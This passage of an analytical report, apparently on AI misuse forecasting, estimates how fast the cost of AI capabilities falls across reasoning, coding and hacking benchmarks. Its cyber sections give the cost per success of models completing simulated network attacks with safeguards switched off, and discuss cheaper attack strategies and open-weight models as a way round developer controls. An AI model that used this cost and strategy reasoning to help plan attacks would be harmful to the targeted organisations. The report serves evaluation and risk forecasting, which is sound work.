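On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles, cost can rise steeply with score among systems available at the same time. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%. That entry cost $0.20 a task, according to an ARC Prize announcement copied on Longterm Wiki. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% for $2.20 a task, and a system that Poetiq built on Gemini 3 Pro scored 54% for $30, slightly more than double the competition entry's score at 150 times its cost.

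*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams in the 2026 competition passed 85% with open-source programs that run offline. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes a limit on competition entries of $50 of computing for 120 tasks, or $0.42 a task. If the 2026 limit was similar, the price of scoring 54% fell at least 70-fold in a year, though the competition uses a different set of hidden puzzles from the one used to test commercial models.

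### When more reasoning costs less

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games, and the model has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% on the benchmark's 55 hidden games at a cost of over $10,000, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score*. Three months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% for $18,817.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort and two harnesses (the software that connects the model to the games). With the standard harness, Astra carries only the notes it writes from one move to the next. The other harness, the provider adapter, also keeps Astra's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations.

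| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

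With the standard harness, going from no reasoning to maximum effort nearly doubled the score and almost halved the cost. Each move presumably took more reasoning, but a model that has worked out how a game works needs fewer moves. At maximum effort with the provider adapter, Astra used about half as many actions per level as the typical human player. On *Science Prediction Universe*, by contrast, maximum effort made an Astra model several times more expensive and no better. Estimating the lowest cost of a capability therefore requires testing several effort levels, because neither the lowest nor the highest is reliably the most economical.

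The harness made an even bigger difference. At low effort, the provider adapter raised the score from 17.5% to 98.0% and reduced the bill by 44%, so each percentage point cost a tenth as much. OpenAI had already noticed this with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of the same two features. Gundlach and colleagues would expect a tenfold fall from about a year or more of progress, but here it took only a change of settings. Readers of a price record can't tell progress from a change of settings unless the testers keep their elicitation constant or report what they changed.

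Astra's best run cost about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried and another $5 for each one they completed, so Astra still cost almost 20 times as much as a person.

### Prices and true costs

A developer's listed price for a model differs from the cost of running it by a profit margin, or by a subsidy if the developer is selling at a loss to win customers. Epoch AI thought that shrinking margins might explain part of the fall in prices, but found no clear evidence of this. In their earlier post, Gundlach and colleagues attributed much of the most dramatic price drops, by factors of 100 to 1,000 a year, to competition and other non-technical causes. Competition can push a price down only until it reaches the cost of running the model, so a forecast that extends such a fall will overestimate how fast prices drop.

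Someone who wants to misuse a model pays what the developer charges, even if that is below the true cost. The true cost matters more for whether a low price will last, because a developer can end a subsidy at any time. That doesn't affect people who run an open-weight model themselves, so the rate at which open-weight prices fall, a factor of about 4.6 a year on both GPQA Diamond and AIME, is safer for predicting lasting access.

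Removing non-technical price changes can also hide changes that matter to small actors. Gundlach and colleagues excluded models with a price of zero, which they took to be promotional offers, and some price rises that occurred when cheap providers stopped offering an old model. Both exclusions make sense for measuring technical progress, but a free trial may be the cheapest access for a teenager with no budget, and losing the only cheap provider is a real price increase.

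### Training on the test

The price at a fixed score is meaningful only if the score still measures the same ability. Developers may train a model on benchmark questions by accident, or use what they know about a benchmark to decide what to train on. If a small, cheap model gets a high score this way, it enters the price record as though it had matched a much stronger one, and the price of that ability seems to fall faster than it does.

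Epoch AI noted that tuning models to benchmarks seems to have become more common since 2024, which is also when its price records began to fall fastest. Some of that acceleration may therefore be an illusion, but Epoch's data isn't enough to determine how much.

Hidden test questions help with only part of the problem. The o3 model that ARC Prize tested in 2024 had trained on 75% of the public practice tasks, and ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with. Developers can also tune the software around a model. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmarks' fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that Poetiq reached 75% on ARC-AGI-2 by adjusting its prompts and code, without specially training the model. One observer objected that the method was specific to ARC-AGI and might not transfer to real problems.

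A cheaper model can nearly match a more expensive one on an older test and still score far lower on a newer one. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, in September 2026 the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1, close to GPT-6's 98.5% and above the 87.5% that had cost thousands of dollars a task in 2024. On the newer ARC-AGI-3, however, DeepSeek scored 3.26%, while GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% even with the less favourable harness.

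Tuning to the older puzzles may explain some of this gap, but the games also require planning and exploration that the puzzles don't. Either way, a forecaster can infer very little from the price of a high ARC-AGI-1 score about when the ability to handle unfamiliar environments will become cheap. A price record for hacking would have the same problem if it relied on old puzzles with published solutions.

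## Price records on coding and long agent tasks

Hacking is more like programming than like answering exam questions or solving grid puzzles. In both hacking and programming, an AI agent (a model that works through many steps using software tools) writes code, runs it and reacts to the result. Price records for this kind of work are shorter and noisier than those for question answering, and estimated rates of decline range from almost nothing to a factor of thousands a year.

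### WeirdML and Aider Polyglot

WeirdML is a set of 19 unusual machine-learning problems. The model writes code for each one and has five rounds to improve it using feedback on its results. In summer 2025, the benchmark's developers ran the major models since 2023 that they could still access and recorded the cost per task. For each accuracy level from 5% to 55%, in five-point steps, they tracked month by month the price of the cheapest model that had reached it.

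The June 2023 version of GPT-4 cost about $0.60 a task. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, later matched its accuracy for about $0.0014 a task, roughly 430 times less.

To combine the levels, the developers divided each price by the price when a model first reached that level, then fitted a single line to the logarithms. They did the same for Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises in six languages, using about a year of data. The halving time, meaning the number of months in which the price falls by half, depended heavily on how they fitted the line:

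| Where the fit assumes the errors are | WeirdML halving time | WeirdML yearly factor | Aider halving time | Aider yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In prices only | 2.37 months | 33 | 2.43 months | 31 |
| In both prices and dates | 1.99 months | 65 | 1.41 months | 365 |
| In dates only | 1.67 months | 146 | 1.03 months | 3,200 |

If the price halves every h months, it falls by a factor of 2^(12/h) in a year, so a small change in h has a large effect. A $10,000 capability would cost about $3 a year later if the factor were 3,200, and over $300 if it were 31.

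Ordinary regression fits a line by measuring errors in price, and scatter in the data makes that line flatter. Measuring errors in dates instead makes the line steeper, which gives a shorter halving time. The two methods would agree if all the points lay on one line. The shorter halving time divided by the longer one equals r², the share of the variation in log price that a straight-line trend explains. This ratio is 0.70 for WeirdML and 0.42 for Aider, so a steady decline explains less than half of the variation in Aider's log prices.

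The developers chose the two-month figure for WeirdML as their headline result. But researchers usually use ordinary regression to forecast the price on a given date, since they know the release dates exactly. Ordinary regression also gives almost the same result for both benchmarks, with prices falling by a factor of a little over 30 a year.

That figure may still be off because the developers used mid-2025 prices for the whole life of each model. This matters little for closed models, whose prices rarely change, but companies that host open-weight models may have charged more earlier on, and the GPT-4 comparison depends on an open-weight model. The accuracy levels also share many models, so eleven falling curves are much weaker evidence than eleven separate benchmarks would be.

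In *The Customer Is the Builder*, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) report that the cheapest run to solve at least 60% of Aider's exercises cost $186.50 in December 2024 and $4.80 by August 2025. The cost per exercise fell 39-fold in eight months, from about $0.83 to $0.02. At that rate, it would fall about 240-fold in a year. But these exercises are short, so their price is a poor guide to the price of a job that takes an agent hours.

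### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is closer to everyday programming. Each task is a real bug report from an open-source project, and the agent must change the code so the project's tests pass. Gundlach and colleagues use the same regression as for GPQA Diamond and estimate that the price at a fixed score fell by a factor of 4.7 a year. The 90% interval runs from 0.68 to 32, and a factor of 0.68 would mean prices rose by almost half each year.

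The interval is so wide because the data include only 21 price points from 19 models, and the main estimate uses just the 13 points on the frontier. Using all 21 points gives a factor of 1.6, with an interval from 0.37 to 6.9. Almost all the models were closed, so there were too few open-weight models to estimate a separate rate for them. The best-known benchmark for coding agents therefore provides no price trend for open-weight models, which small actors can keep and modify.

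### Coding prices in 2026

More coding benchmarks reported their costs in 2026. *SWE Atlas* (2026) tests whether agents can answer questions about a large body of code and write tests for it. *SWEeper-Bench* (2026) asks them to find and fix bugs in interactive software by using it in a browser. Dividing the cost per attempt by the success rate gives approximate costs per success:

| Task | Model | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success |
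|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code questions and test writing | Gemini 3 Flash | $0.35 | 15% | $2.33 |
| Code questions and test writing | GPT-5.3 Codex | $1.15 | 35% | $3.29 |
| Code questions and test writing | GPT-5.4 | $1.90 | 40% | $4.75 |
| Finding and fixing bugs | Grok 4.6 | $6.41 | 59% | $10.86 |

On the code questions and test writing, the weakest model in the table had the lowest cost per success. Going from GPT-5.3 Codex to GPT-5.4 added $0.75 per attempt and five successes per hundred attempts, or $15 for each additional success.

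Longer tasks cost much more. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) has agents make a series of changes to a software project, each building on the last. One series cost $69 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, $88 with Claude Opus 4.6 and over $100 with Gemini 3 Pro, though Gemini scored lower than Opus.

These figures come from different tasks at single points in time, so they can't show whether prices are still falling. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) covers a longer period with a price index for text and code models. Adjusted for capability, the price per token fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, but it did not fall in the last seven months of that period. The index follows the general level of list prices, so the price of the cheapest capable model, which matters more for misuse, can fall without the index showing it.

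Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task but couldn't tell whether it had risen or fallen. The available counts of tokens per task all came from the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to apply them to every earlier month. Without new counts each month, an index can't show whether a model has started using more or fewer tokens for the same task.

### Why agent runs are harder to price

A model answering an exam question reads it once and writes one reply. An agent may take hundreds of steps, and at each one the software around it usually sends the model the whole record of the run so far. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the record is 100,000 tokens long after 50 steps, but the model has read about 2.55 million tokens in total. In a run twice as long, it would read almost four times as many.

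Developers charge less, often about a tenth of the normal price, for text that the model has recently read and that they have kept in a cache. At $2 per million tokens, the reading in this example would cost $5.10 without the discount and $0.69 with it. A developer could therefore make agents several times cheaper or more expensive by changing only its cache price. Gundlach and colleagues left cached tokens out of their GPQA Diamond estimates because these tokens had little effect on the cost. Cached tokens made up a large part of the cost on SWE-bench Verified, but no record of past cache prices existed, so that estimate uses recent prices.

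Costs also grow within a job. In *SlopCodeBench* (2026), where agents repeatedly extend their own code as new requirements arrive, the average cost of each stage more than doubled from the start to the end of a problem. None of the 15 models passed every test at every stage of any of the 36 problems, so the usual formula gives them all an infinite cost per complete success.

Retries make the cost less predictable. An agent that fails a test may fix the mistake in a minute or spend the rest of its budget on a bad idea. The surrounding software also affects the cost because it controls which tools the agent has, what it remembers and when it stops. On SWEeper-Bench, most models ran in their own developer's software, so the results reflect the model and software together. Grok 4.6 and Qwen 3.8 Flash had nearly the same success rate, but Grok took 12 minutes per task and Qwen took 102.

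Long tasks can also become cheaper suddenly. Suppose an agent must get all ten steps of a job right, with the same chance of success at each step. At 50% per step, it completes the job once in 1,024 attempts on average, and at 70%, about once in 35. If the cost per attempt stays the same, the cost per success falls 29-fold, although the success rate per step rises by only 20 percentage points. The effect is weaker for real agents because they can sometimes repair a mistake. But a price record for single steps could easily fail to show a sharp fall in the price of the whole job.

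### Whether the costs last

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), argues that agents manage longer tasks partly because people spend more on each one. His evidence comes from METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Since 2023 the longest horizon has doubled about every 129 days, according to Malo and colleagues.

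Ord calculates a model's hourly cost by dividing the budget it needs to reach a given horizon by the length of that horizon. Grok 4 cost $0.40 an hour at its cheapest and $13 an hour by the point where extra spending had almost stopped helping. OpenAI's o3 cost $40 an hour at its cheapest and $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half, compared with $120 an hour for a human engineer. Models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour. Ord warns that METR had only estimated the prices of the OpenAI models, and that the true costs may be several times lower.

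Ord argues more broadly that these costs will last. Reinforcement learning seems to help largely by teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning. Developers pay for training once and can spread that cost over all their users, but the extra reasoning adds to the cost of every task. Ord estimates from OpenAI's charts for its first reasoning model that matching the gain from 100 times more reasoning would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. If he is right, developers can't easily avoid the cost of long reasoning by training more.

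METR's data on individual runs cast doubt on the hourly figures. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29, while Ord's method requires a budget of over $10 per task to reach a horizon in that range. The budget is larger because the horizon also depends on successes on much longer tasks, which cost more. For recent leading models, successful runs near the 50% horizon cost about 3% as much as a person would, and this share has not trended upward from one model to the next. Including failed runs would double it to about 6%, assuming a 50% success rate and that failed runs cost as much as successful ones.

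Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI makes a different objection in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). He accepts that new abilities can be expensive to use at first. But Ord compared only models that were among the best when they came out, so the comparison can't show how cheap the same ability became later. Developers can lower the cost by distilling larger models into smaller ones, teaching models to reason more briefly, and running them on better chips.

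Denain's example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini at high reasoning effort used about 43 million output tokens to score about 27%. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million to reach that score. Because GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, the cost fell only about threefold, equivalent to about fivefold a year. Denain estimates, very roughly, that costs generally fall five- to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a task that first costs $50,000 would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

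Epoch AI's later study, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), supports him. It finds that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 13 a year since 2023, but its five benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games, not coding.

Denain's argument is more relevant to predicting when a small actor can afford a fixed capability. Ord himself expects expensive abilities to get cheaper after a delay. But Denain also lists reasons the fall in price might slow, and these apply particularly to long agent tasks. Models below a certain size may never make good general agents, however well developers train them. Distilled models also tend to be brittle, and benchmarks may overstate their abilities. If the price of the $50,000 task stopped falling at $500, someone with $50 would never be able to afford it.

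### Records get dearer while fixed levels get cheaper

Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running the best available model has risen by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, depending on the benchmark. The following invented prices per task show how this can happen while every fixed score gets ten times cheaper each year:

| Score | Now | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $1 | $0.10 | $0.01 |
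| 75% | Out of reach | $5 | $0.50 |
| 85% | Out of reach | Out of reach | $25 |

The price of the record score rises fivefold a year, from $1 to $5 to $25, so someone who always buys the best model pays more every year. After two years, a buyer who only needs a score of 60% pays a hundredth of the original price.

On *Razavi-Bench* (2026), a set of questions about electronic circuits, the cost of reaching a given score fell sharply. But the cost of a fully correct answer to any one question rose, because answers got longer faster than tokens got cheaper.

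The invented prices also imply longer and longer delays. An actor who can spend $0.10 per task can afford the 60% level one year after a model first reaches it, the 75% level after 1.7 years, and the 85% level after 2.4 years. If record prices rise by a factor of g a year and fixed levels get cheaper by a factor of r a year, the delay grows by ln(g)/ln(r) years each year. With g between 3 and 18 and r between 5 and 10, the delay grows by between half a year and 1.8 years each year.

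A calendar rule that assumes a constant delay would then become less accurate each year, which would be a good reason to track prices instead. But the sample includes only seven record-setting models on GPQA Diamond and five each on AIME and SWE-bench Verified. The price may also fall faster at high scores, as it did on GPQA Diamond, which would make the delay grow more slowly.

Progress in coding also seems to depend less on higher spending. Gundlach and colleagues found that record scores improved 12% faster than cost-adjusted scores on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 48% faster on GPQA Diamond.

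### An expensive first success is a warning only if someone pays for it

The long delay after an expensive first success is useful only if someone observes that success. Suppose an agent can carry out a dangerous task for $50,000 per success, the price falls tenfold a year, and the actors of concern have $500. Testers willing to spend $50,000 could see the success two years before those actors can afford it. Testers with $5,000 would probably see it one year before, and testers with $500 would see it at about the same time the actors could afford it.

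If testers can spend S on one success, the actor's budget is B, and the cost per success falls by a factor of r each year, the testers can expect at most ln(S/B)/ln(r) years of warning. They will get less if the first success costs less than S or if they test only occasionally. Increasing S tenfold adds one year of warning if r is 10, but only about eight months if r is just over 30, as found on WeirdML and Aider. Testing is also expensive, since one success on each of ten such tasks would cost about $500,000.

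Few coding evaluations are designed to give this warning. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) notes that research on coding agents has focused almost entirely on accuracy and treated cost as an afterthought. METR spends heavily, but it aims to find each model's best performance. It often keeps running a model well after the results have stopped improving, so its total spending doesn't measure the minimum cost of that performance. According to Malo and colleagues, METR no longer actively updates the series, which covers models released up to April 2026.

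Testers who can't afford enough attempts to see an agent complete a whole job could measure its success rate on each step separately and multiply the rates. This would probably underestimate the cost of the whole job. On SWE-Milestone, agents did well when given each change as a separate task, but their mistakes accumulated when they had to make the changes in sequence.

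## Cyber tests that record what each success cost

Until recently, people testing AI systems on hacking had little reason to record costs. Models got stuck early and extra tokens rarely helped, so testers capped each attempt at a modest budget and reported only the success rate. In a joint study, AISI and Irregular found that this changed with models released in November 2025, which could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. A few tests have since recorded what a successful attack costs, but too few to show how fast that cost falls.

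### What a larger budget buys

AISI allowed each attempt up to 50 million tokens. Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns, where a turn is one action by the model and the response to it. Both used software that condensed earlier parts of a run so the model could keep working after filling its memory. On AISI's tasks, the success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. Newer models gained more than older ones. For about 8% of the tasks, models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

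None of these attempts was expensive. With the 50-million-token cap, an attempt cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular paid under $1 per attempt on its easier challenges, up to $20 on most of the harder ones and nearly $100 on a few. Stopping at 10 million tokens would have saved a few dollars per attempt, but testers would have recorded 8% of the tasks as impossible. Most of the expense comes from running many tasks several times each. AISI warns that the two groups ran too few attempts to estimate the success rates precisely.

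Extra tokens seem to help more in hacking than in programming. McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models tested on 71 AISI hacking puzzles were still improving at the 50-million-token cap. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, raising the budget from about 16 million tokens to 30 million added only 0.3 percentage points. A test with a small token budget is therefore more likely to miss a capability in hacking than in programming.

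They also examined why newer models score higher, and found that these models solved tasks older ones couldn't and were more consistent. The newer models didn't always use fewer tokens on tasks that older models could already do, although the reductions on hacking puzzles were among the largest. Greater consistency and lower token use both make a hacking task cheaper, even at constant token prices.

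### Why cost per success falls and then rises

With a very small budget, the testers pay only for failures. As the budget grows, some attempts succeed and the cost per success falls. It rises again once most of the attempts still running are ones where the model has made a fatal mistake or hit a problem it can't solve.

AISI gives the example of a model whose success rate might rise from 5% with 2 million tokens to 30% with 50 million. If the rate rises with the logarithm of the budget, and every attempt uses its whole budget, the cost in tokens works out as follows:

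| Token budget per attempt | Success rate | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0% | No successes |
| 1.5 million | 2.8% | 54 million |
| 2 million | 5% | 40 million |
| 3 million | 8.1% | 37 million |
| 10 million | 17.5% | 57 million |
| 50 million | 30% | 167 million |

In general, if the success rate is k × ln(b/b₀), where b is the budget and b₀ is the budget at which successes begin, the tokens per success are b / (k × ln(b/b₀)). This is lowest when b is e (about 2.7) times b₀. Allowing for the fact that successful attempts stop early would lower the last figure in the table to about 130 million, but the tokens per success would still fall and then rise as the budget grows.

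The highest-scoring budget is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker would have to pay. In this example, the cost per success at 50 million tokens is about 4.5 times the lowest available. Going from 10 million to 50 million adds 40 million tokens per attempt and 12.5 successes per hundred attempts, so each additional success takes 320 million tokens. An attacker with many similar targets would do better to make more, shorter attempts.

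That reasoning fails for tasks that can't be done quickly. Models solved 8% of AISI's tasks only with more than 10 million tokens, and short attempts at those tasks would probably have failed however many the attacker made. A cost curve for a group of tasks can have its lowest point at a budget too small for the hardest ones, which may also be the most dangerous. Testers would need a separate curve for each important task, which would take many more attempts.

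### From half an attack to a whole one

Hacking puzzles test single skills, while a cyber range tests whether a model can carry out an entire attack on a simulated computer network. AISI's range The Last Ones has 32 steps, ending with control of the whole network, and AISI estimates a human would need about 20 hours to complete it.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed an average of 16 steps with a budget of 100 million tokens and never reached the end. A run of 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

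In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave only to selected organisations, became the first to complete the full range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of the model finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. The newer version of Mythos Preview also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, where the earlier version had got stuck.

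AISI gave token budgets for these runs but no dollar costs. Ten attempts could use at most a billion tokens in total, so the average per completion, counting failed attempts, was at most 333 million tokens with the first version of Mythos Preview and 167 million with the newer one. This upper limit halved without Anthropic announcing a new model.

The results for Opus 4.6 give only a lower limit on the cost of a completion. Ten failed attempts at $85 each come to $850, and by the rule for a run of failures, a completion would have cost at least a third of that, or about $280. The actual cost might have been $300, or the model might not have succeeded at any cost.

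Partial progress can't be converted into a price for the full attack. Dividing $85 by 16 steps gives a little over $5 a step, or about $170 for all 32, but this assumes that the later steps are no harder than the earlier ones and that a model never gets stuck. The number of steps completed still indicates that a model is getting closer to a full attack, which a plain record of failures would not.

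Both ranges were also easier than many real targets. The model started with access to a network that nobody was defending, and setting off a security alert had no consequences.

### Zero Energy

AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the office network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones and no planted route for a model to find.

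AISI tested three OpenAI models. The costs and times below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Model | Successful runs | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | None | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | $429 | 42.6 hours |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 | 15.4 hours |

A fault in AISI's infrastructure ended a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Every completed run succeeded, so the cost per success is the average cost of a run. The published figures are medians, so the average would be higher if a few runs were unusually long. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

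Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes important caveats to these prices. AISI switched off the safeguards that limit the public models' help with hacking. The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching for or responding to intruders. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but they effectively started as an attacker with a foothold. The $168 therefore leaves out some or all of the cost of getting in. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

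The range was also smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but less to search through. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" for what these models can do. More effort on elicitation might also lower the cost.

The lack of defenders probably affects the cost per success most. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* includes short tasks on evasion, where GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. Astra succeeded every time on the other two kinds of short task. The newer model was much better at attacking but hardly any better at evasion. If defenders stopped half of the attempts on a network like Zero Energy, the cost per success would double to about $340 for an attacker who could keep trying. An attacker who lost access after the first failure couldn't try again, however much they spent.

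### No price before the first success

Cost per success is undefined until a model succeeds at least once. After testing GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy, AISI would have known how much the failed attempts cost, but it would have had no cost per success to extrapolate from.

The first measured cost per success, GPT-6 Astra's $429, was already below the $1,000 that Irregular thinks some attackers can afford, so tracking the cost would have given no warning about those attackers. If costs fall by a factor of five to ten a year, someone with only $50 would have to wait six to nine months for the cost to fall from $168 to $50.

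These waits apply only to someone who can get the model to help. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and extra checks on people who want broader access for security work.

An earlier model may also have had the capability, but at a high cost that nobody paid. AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. To illustrate with hypothetical numbers, if each attempt had cost $400 and had a 1% chance of success, a success would have cost $40,000 on average, and testers would have needed about 300 attempts, or $120,000, for a 95% chance of seeing one. With that budget, they might have recorded a cost of $40,000 per success for Sol and a drop of more than 90-fold with the next model. With an ordinary budget, they would have seen only failures from Sol, then success in every completed run of the next model.

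The same thing happened on many smaller tasks. Irregular's FrontierCyber has 226 challenges on real software and devices, with no planted weaknesses. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 and GPT-6 Astra solved 86, so at least 52 challenges have a cost per success for the first time. On the challenges that Irregular rated hard, the success rate rose from 17% to 39%, which would more than halve the cost per success if attempts cost the same. Irregular says successful runs were also substantially cheaper at equal token prices, but gives no dollar figures. Neither model solved any challenge in the top "Elite" category, so those challenges still have no cost per success, and the results don't show how soon a model will solve them.

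Predicting the first success requires a measure other than price. AISI uses the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with an 80% success rate and 2.5 million tokens. This was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months for the leading models. At that rate, starting from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes, models would reach 20-hour tasks in early 2028, but Mythos Preview completed the 20-hour range in April 2026.

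The comparison isn't quite fair to the trend, because the range runs had 40 times as many tokens and the first version of Mythos Preview succeeded in only 30% of them. Mythos Preview was also well ahead of the earlier trend on AISI's ordinary tasks. But a dangerous capability may first appear as an unreliable success on a large token budget, and a trend based on reliable success with few tokens can easily miss its arrival by a year or more.

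### Cheaper models with more attempts

Once a task has been solved, the most capable model may not be the cheapest way to solve it again. *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) reports on tests that the security company XBOW published in August 2026. XBOW found that several mid-tier models had become good enough at long hacking tasks to compete with the leading models. A cheaper model can outperform a more expensive one because users can give it more time or more attempts for the same money.

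A low price is useless if the model almost never succeeds. Albert Ziegler, XBOW's head of AI, said this was the case half a year earlier, when an open-source model working on a long, complex task "would just get lost". He said the cheaper models then crossed a threshold and suddenly became worth using.

This group includes GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that costs roughly half as much as Opus 4.6 for a range run of the same length. XBOW's finding shows that a price record based only on the leading models could miss the cheapest way to carry out an attack. It doesn't show how large the saving is, because Johnson gives no cost per success for any model in the group.

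The way people organise the models can also change the cost. Johnson describes an experiment by Anthropic in which agents searched 15 open-source projects for vulnerabilities. Agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million tokens, while agents that shared information found 266 using 27 million. Sharing information cut the tokens used per vulnerability from about 310,000 to about 100,000.

It's hard to tell what each vulnerability cost to find without a record of the spending. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) looked at 21 organisations that had used Mythos Preview to check their software. In May 2026, these organisations recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic's programme for them included up to $100 million in credits, so the increase may partly reflect more searching. Epoch AI found it unclear how much better the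 model was at finding vulnerabilities on a fixed budget. Its clearer advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which bugs mattered. Both reduce the time people spend checking results, which the token bill doesn't include.

### The same browser bug at three prices

Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* comes closest to a price record for a single hacking task. Xint, which sells automated security testing, asked seven publicly available models to find the same critical bug in a web browser's software. Xint says the bug was not in their training data. The best of the earlier models ran for 25 hours and cost $350 without finding it. Finding the bug cost $43 in July 2026 and $4.24 by September, in a search that took 13 minutes.

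The price fell tenfold from July to September. At that rate, it would fall a millionfold in a year, which is not a usable forecast. The earlier $350 doesn't help to estimate a rate either, because it was spent on an attempt that failed. Xint also gives two dates for that failure, May in one place and eight months before the report in another.

This evidence covers one bug and comes from a vendor that benefits if customers think hacking is getting cheaper. Xint also chose a bug it already knew about. An attacker searching unfamiliar software would have to pay for the searches that find nothing, then work out how to exploit any bug they found, so the $4.24 is a small part of what an attack would cost. The fall is still strikingly large, and a similar test on fifty bugs, with several attempts at each, would be far more informative than most existing cyber price data.

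### Reasoning, coding and hacking compared

Zero Energy also has prices for only two models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out about two months apart. The cost per success fell by a factor of 2.6 from the first to the second. At that pace it would fall nearly 300-fold in a year, but two models from the same company are not enough to establish a trend.

The domains also differ in how reliable a model has to be before people will use it. A programmer needs the whole change to work, because repairing a bad one takes time, while an attacker with many possible victims can put up with frequent failures. A model can therefore be cheap enough per attempt for misuse before it is reliable enough for ordinary work.

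| Domain | Yearly factor of decline | Period | Reliability required | Quality of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and mathematics | Mostly 5 to 10, though estimates for single benchmarks range from about 3 to 900 | 2023 to late 2025 | One correct answer that the user can recognise | Best of the three, with dozens of prices for some benchmarks, but tuning to the tests may exaggerate the fall |
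| Coding and long agent tasks | About 5 on SWE-bench Verified (interval 0.7 to 32); a little over 30 on WeirdML and Aider Polyglot | 2023 to late 2025 | The whole job has to work, and mistakes accumulate over long jobs | Weak, with 21 price points on SWE-bench Verified and mostly short tasks elsewhere |
| Hacking | Unknown; 2.6-fold between two models on Zero Energy and tenfold in two months on one browser bug | July to November 2026 | One success in many attempts against many targets; near certainty against a single guarded one | Very weak for trends, with two prices per task and one of the two records from a vendor |

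Anyone forecasting the price of hacking has to use a rate from the other two domains. If the cost of completing Zero Energy falls by a factor of five to ten a year, it will drop from $168 to $10 in 1.2 to 1.8 years. At the factor of 30 found on short coding tasks, it will take ten months. Coding is the closer match to hacking, but its rate is less certain, so the range of ten months to 1.8 years is probably too narrow.

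## How soon cheap open-weight models match the frontier

Most of the prices for hacking tasks so far come from closed models, whose developers can refuse requests, watch for misuse and ban users. An actor who wants to avoid these controls needs an open-weight model, so the date when open-weight models catch up may matter more to them than the price of the leading closed models.

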